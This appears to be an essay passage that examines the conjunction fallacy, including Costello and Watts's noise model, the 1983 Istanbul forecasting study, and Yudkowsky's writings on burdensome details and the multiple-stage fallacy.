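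Hertwig's complaint does apply to the wording in Istanbul, which joined two nouns, "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension". A forecaster who took this to mean either event would be right to give it a higher probability than the suspension alone. But this reading fits the estimates poorly, because it implies that forecasters put the chance of any invasion of Poland below half a percent at a time when Western speculation about one was widespread.

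### Random noise

It is also possible that people reason correctly from unreliable memories. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, suppose that someone estimates a probability by recalling a sample of episodes and counting those in which the event occurred. Each time, there is some chance d, below one half, of misreading an episode. An episode counts toward B if B occurred and the person reads it correctly, or if B didn't occur and the person misreads it, so the average estimate is

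(1 − d) × P(B) + d × (1 − P(B)) = (1 − 2d) × P(B) + d.

Noise therefore pushes estimates of rare events upward. If the noise is the same for "A and B", the average estimate for B exceeds the average for the conjunction by

(1 − 2d) × [P(B) − P(A and B)],

which can't be negative. One person's two estimates may still come out in the wrong order by chance, but the averages of two large groups should not. Using geometric means doesn't help, because the model makes high counts less likely for the conjunction across the whole range. Equal noise can't explain Istanbul.

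Costello and Watts therefore assume extra noise for conjunctions, since recognizing one takes two decisions. If the error rate rises by Δd, the conjunction gets the higher average whenever

Δd × [1 − 2P(A and B)] > (1 − 2d) × [P(B) − P(A and B)].

For rare events, this requires only a very small extra error rate. If the true chance of a suspension is .1% and d is 5%, an extra .1 percentage points is enough.

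Some independent evidence supports the idea of extra noise. When people estimated the proportions of colored shapes they had just seen on a screen, their estimates for conjunctions such as "red square" varied more and were further from the truth. Costello and Watts got the best fit with d at 5% and Δd at 4%. With those values, estimates would average about 5% for a suspension with a true chance of .1%, and about 9% for a conjunction half as likely.

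So the model can produce an error in the right direction. But nearly all of that 9% is noise, so pairing the suspension with an unrelated rare event should raise the estimate almost as much as pairing it with an invasion of Poland. That would be easy to test, and a similar increase would be surprising if the causal story matters as much as Tversky and Kahneman think.

Some experiments suggest that the story matters less. Costello and Watts report that Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) found people broke the rule as often when a conjunction joined a fact about Linda to one about a different person as when both facts were about her. People broke it just as often in questions about the eyes and hair of imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotype. These results seem to conflict with the heart-attack problem, where asking about a different man's age halved the errors. Costello and Watts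 explain that drop by noting that the change also lowers the real probability of the conjunction.

They also cite experiments on bets about unique future events, including a 2002 study by Sides, Osherson, Bonini and Viale, in which people frequently committed the fallacy. These events are much closer to the Poland question than the Linda problem is, and a bet doesn't depend on how people interpret "probable". People choosing between two bets have also read about both events, so a forgotten cause can't explain why they pick the one that is harder to win.

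## Yudkowsky's use of the study in writing about the future

Many of these disputes were already in print in 2006, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the Istanbul result to warn people who predict the future. He treated the psychology as settled. On a mailing list that August, Richard Loosemore had suggested that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". Yudkowsky (2006) replied that experiments had repeatedly ruled this out, and that he was only reporting "the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science". Loosemore also thought the shortcuts behind such answers might be part of a useful system of reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that they often give good results, and said that psychologists discover them through the errors they cause.

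Six days later, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, wrote that the conjunction fallacy "has survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it". This is about right if it means that people still break the conjunction rule when they bet money, but it is too strong as a description of the literature. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had already cut violations to 13% by asking "how many", and in Kahneman's joint experiments with Hertwig, the effect had appeared or disappeared depending on the choice of filler items.

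### Global risks

The draft became a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. After discussing the Linda problem and the die game, Yudkowsky quotes the Poland question and says that the fallacy "similarly applies to futurological forecasts". This is a modest extrapolation from forecasts that looked about a year ahead. If professional forecasters can overrate a one-line scenario about the next year, there is no obvious reason why they would judge a long scenario about the next century any better.

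The chapter's next example involves students at the Wharton business school who were due to travel to Bangkok. Three groups said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Yudkowsky reports average offers of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights and $7.44 to cover the whole trip. Each policy includes everything the one before it covers, so the offers should have gone up, but students offered more than twice as much for the narrowest policy as for the broadest.

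*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) reports the experiment and describes the choices as hypothetical, so nobody had to pay. It was also an indirect test, like the one in Istanbul. Willingness to pay reflects dread as well as probability, but dread doesn't justify the pattern, because the policy for the whole trip gives someone terrified of an attack on the flight home the same protection.

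Yudkowsky suspects that governments and donors make the same mistake. He conjectures that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from waging war with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) than for a defense against a nanotechnological attack from any source. The general defense would be more useful, but the threat it addresses is less vivid. As a real-world example, he cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A narrow defense can still be worth funding, for example if it is much cheaper or much more likely to work.

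Detail can reassure people as well as frighten them. Suppose an expert says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, and that the failure of any one could be fatal. If each safeguard independently has a 90% chance of holding, all five will hold only 59% of the time, however thorough the list sounds. The argument would be much stronger if any one safeguard were enough, and it can be hard to tell from the expert's tone which is the case.

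Yudkowsky connects this to an older finding by Tversky and Kahneman, that people overestimate the chance that many events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, for example, at least one occurs about 52% of the time. Humanity could likewise go extinct in the next century through any of the dangers in the book or through one that nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky remarks that a list joined by "or" makes "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", and he quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers avoid such lists when they sum up a case.

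This is a decent reason to think that people neglect the total risk, but it doesn't show how large the total is. A long list of dangers can also lead people to overestimate the total, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten independent dangers each have a true probability of 0.5%, the chance of at least one is about 5%. Someone who is reluctant to go below 2% for any danger, and so assigns 2% to each, will put that chance at about 18%.

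### The posts of September 2007

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in three blog posts. In *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007), he describes the people in Istanbul as "115 professional analysts", though Tversky and Kahneman said only that most of the 115 were professional analysts. He quotes the two statements word for word. He says that because each group saw only one of them, there is "no possibility" that the first group took its statement to mean a suspension without an invasion. That goes too far, since some of the group could still have imagined a sudden suspension with no invasion. He ends by asking readers whether they have a favorite futurist, and how many details that person adds to the predictions.

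The second post, *Conjunction Controversy*, defends the standard interpretation. The economist Jason Collins reprints much of it in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (2019). In the passages he quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the usual answers about Linda would be wrong even if people read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". Most bank tellers, even those who once went on anti-nuclear demonstrations, are probably not active feminists, so "bank teller and not a feminist" should still rank above "feminist bank teller". (This depends on a guess about bank tellers, and the sketch of Linda leads many readers to guess the opposite.) He also cites a two-group version in which 86 people ranked five statements. The conjunction had a mean rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where a lower number means more probable.

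Yudkowsky concludes that research has "nearly absolutely nailed down" the conventional explanation, representativeness. His "ultimate proof" is the almost perfect match between judgments of resemblance and judgments of probability. His case is strong for the Linda problem, but nobody measured resemblance for the Poland question, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained that result mainly by the causal link between the invasion and the diplomatic break. The evidence about Linda therefore can't settle why the forecasters answered as they did.

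### What could the forecasters have done?

The third post, *Burdensome Details*, has had the most readers and contains the most original argument. It opens with a line from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Mikado*, in which Pooh-Bah explains that the details in his invented account of an execution were meant to lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". Tversky and Kahneman had used the same line in 1983 to make the same point about scenarios.

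Yudkowsky then asks how the forecasters could have done better. The standard remedy for the conjunction fallacy is to notice that one statement contains the other, but no forecaster in Istanbul saw both statements or knew what the experiment was about. They would have needed a habit that works on a single statement. He says that learning to spot the direct comparison addresses only a symptom of the problem.

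In this post he misquotes the question, writing that the forecasters judged an invasion "followed by" a suspension, where the original has "and". The change puts the events in order and suggests that the first causes the second. It has confused at least one reader, who compares the question to "Going to the beach then to the city" in a comment on *Burdensome Details*. That is a fair parallel to Yudkowsky's wording but not to the sentence the forecasters read.

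Yudkowsky's main advice is to be alarmed by the word "and". He thinks the forecasters should have been shocked that anyone would ask them to endorse two details at once, and should have cut their estimate by "a factor of four, at least". Dividing .47% by four gives about .12%, which is 84% of the .14% that the other group gave for a suspension alone. Dividing by exactly four is right only if 84% of suspensions would come with an invasion of Poland, and if fewer would, the cut should be larger. His "at least" allows for this, but it also means that forecasters can't get a usable number from the experiment.

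Some details also lower a prediction's probability more than others. In "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a protest from Washington", the protest should barely lower the probability, because Washington would almost certainly protest if Russia invaded. A forecaster who automatically marked down any prediction containing "and" would badly misjudge this one, and would also miss conjunctions that don't use the word, such as "feminist bank teller".

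A more basic problem is that the penalty may correct the wrong estimate. An early commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that forecasters who know that details distort their judgment still don't know by how much, or whether their estimate with the detail is too high or their estimate without it too low. Suppose .47% was a good estimate for the conjunction. Then the forecasters who never read about Poland estimated too low, and cutting .47% to .12% would have made the better estimate worse. The year 1983 passed without an invasion or a suspension, but that was very probable on either estimate, so it doesn't help decide between them.

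Yudkowsky suggests that it might have helped the group asked only about a suspension to think of possible reasons for one, because the question was about a suspension "for any reason" and not a sudden one "for no reason". This advice would raise the lower estimate, while the penalty on "and" would reduce the higher one. He doesn't say how far to take either correction. People can also imagine too many reasons, as Tetlock's specialists did when they worked through scenarios and then gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

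Sometimes a detail makes a claim easier to believe for good reason. Another commenter on *Burdensome Details*, Hastings, gives a very long number and says it has a factor beginning with 2. Readers can't easily check this, and Hastings had planned to lie one time in a hundred. In a second statement, Hastings names the factor. Anyone with a computer can then do the division in seconds and become almost certain of both statements. Richard Kennaway replied that the result of the division is new information, and that the conjunction rule still holds between two judgments made with the same information. He is right about the rule, but a reader who had automatically marked down the more detailed claim would have ended up further from the truth. The question about Poland had no detail that forecasters could check so easily, and at most reminded them of a possibility.

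### Adding absurdities

Yudkowsky also proposes a way to do the arithmetic. He defines the "absurdity" of a claim using the logarithm of its probability:

absurdity of A = −log₂ P(A).

The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the probability. One bit means 1/2, two bits mean 1/4 and four bits mean 1/16. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding bits, which is easier to do in one's head.

In *Burdensome Details*, he applies this to the question about President Reagan. Reagan might or might not cut money for local governments (1 bit), but he seems very unlikely to support unwed mothers (4 bits). The total is

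1 + 4 = 5 bits,

or a probability of 1/32, about 3%. Yudkowsky thinks that people average the absurdities instead of adding them. The average is 2.5 bits, or about 18%, which is much higher than the 6% for supporting unwed mothers alone. So averaging would produce the error that most respondents made. Averaging can't account for every violation, as the problem about Peter the runner showed, but adding is a good defense against it.

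The sum of 5 bits is correct only if the two policies are independent. One reader suggested in a comment that Reagan might support unwed mothers as part of a deal to get his spending cuts. If he would get the cuts in 90% of the cases where he gave the support, the second detail adds only .15 bits. The conjunction then has a probability of 5.6%, which is close to the 6.25% for the support alone, though it can't be higher.

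Such links matter a great deal in the Poland example. A forecaster who gives an invasion a 2% chance (5.6 bits), and a suspension a 25% chance if the invasion happens (2 bits), should, as before, give both together a .5% chance. Adding the bits for a suspension in general, say 6.6 for a 1% chance, would give .02%, which is 25 times too low. Adding bits works only when the bits for each detail are calculated assuming the earlier details are true.

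### "How do we know this detail?"

The last piece of advice is to take a story apart and ask how anyone knows each detail. Yudkowsky recalls describing the Poland experiment to someone captivated by a futurist's theories, who couldn't see how it applied to those theories. Yudkowsky replied that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than to replicate through black holes that advanced civilizations build because universes evolved to make them do it. The other person then seemed to see the connection.

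The theory's supporters had presented evidence that universes replicate, and their listener had counted it as evidence for the whole theory. Yudkowsky asks for separate support for each part. When someone predicts that China will reject an arms-control agreement and start a nanotechnological arms race, he asks why it should be China. This is better advice than the penalty on "and", because it works for any wording and doesn't need a fixed number. It also lets a forecaster keep any detail that has good support. Asking for that support doesn't imply that the core claim is unlikely, and the conjunction rule gives no reason to think it is. Under that rule, the elaborate theory is less likely than the simple one, but both could still be likely or both very unlikely.

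But a forecaster may not be asserting every detail. In an early comment on *Burdensome Details*, a reader named Richard argues that most detailed scenarios mean "something like this will happen". The novel *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of coming true as written, yet it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who would struggle with the abstract version. If China is just an example of a country that might reject an agreement, asking how anyone knows it will be China misses the point. Richard admits that some readers will mistake the details for the claim. An author can prevent much of this confusion by saying which details are essential and giving a probability for the general claim.

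People still refer to these posts when they discuss forecasts. In September 2025, for example, a comment on a post called "My AI Predictions for 2027" linked to *Conjunction Fallacy*.

### Too many steps

A skeptic can also misuse the conjunction rule by dividing an event into many steps, giving each a cautious probability and multiplying the results. Yudkowsky once called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and later renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy.

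Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6% for all six. By March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but Yudkowsky notes that prediction markets put it at 74%.

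Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast might not have been crazy, but he objects to the figures for the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be better. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, he thinks, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. The errors from that last habit compound over many steps. If ten steps each have a 95% chance given the earlier ones, the whole plan has about a 60% chance. Someone who puts each step at 80% because 95% sounds overconfident will get about 11%.

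A wiki page on the Alignment Forum, *Multiple stage fallacy*, adds that such arguments may sound more convincing to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. If so, the advice in *Burdensome Details* could backfire, because a reader who has learned to distrust every added condition is easily misled by a long list of them.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one person recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting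 tournament, broke questions into steps all the time. Another thought Kaufman might still have adjusted too little for success at the earlier steps, because if a body had stayed safely frozen for that long, cryonics had probably become big and successful.

Yudkowsky says that he has never reasoned by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, and he recommends that nobody else do so. His objections don't support a ban, because the mistakes he describes are in the numbers people put in. The multiplication is always valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the chapter on global risks relies on it in warning about reassurances with five parts.
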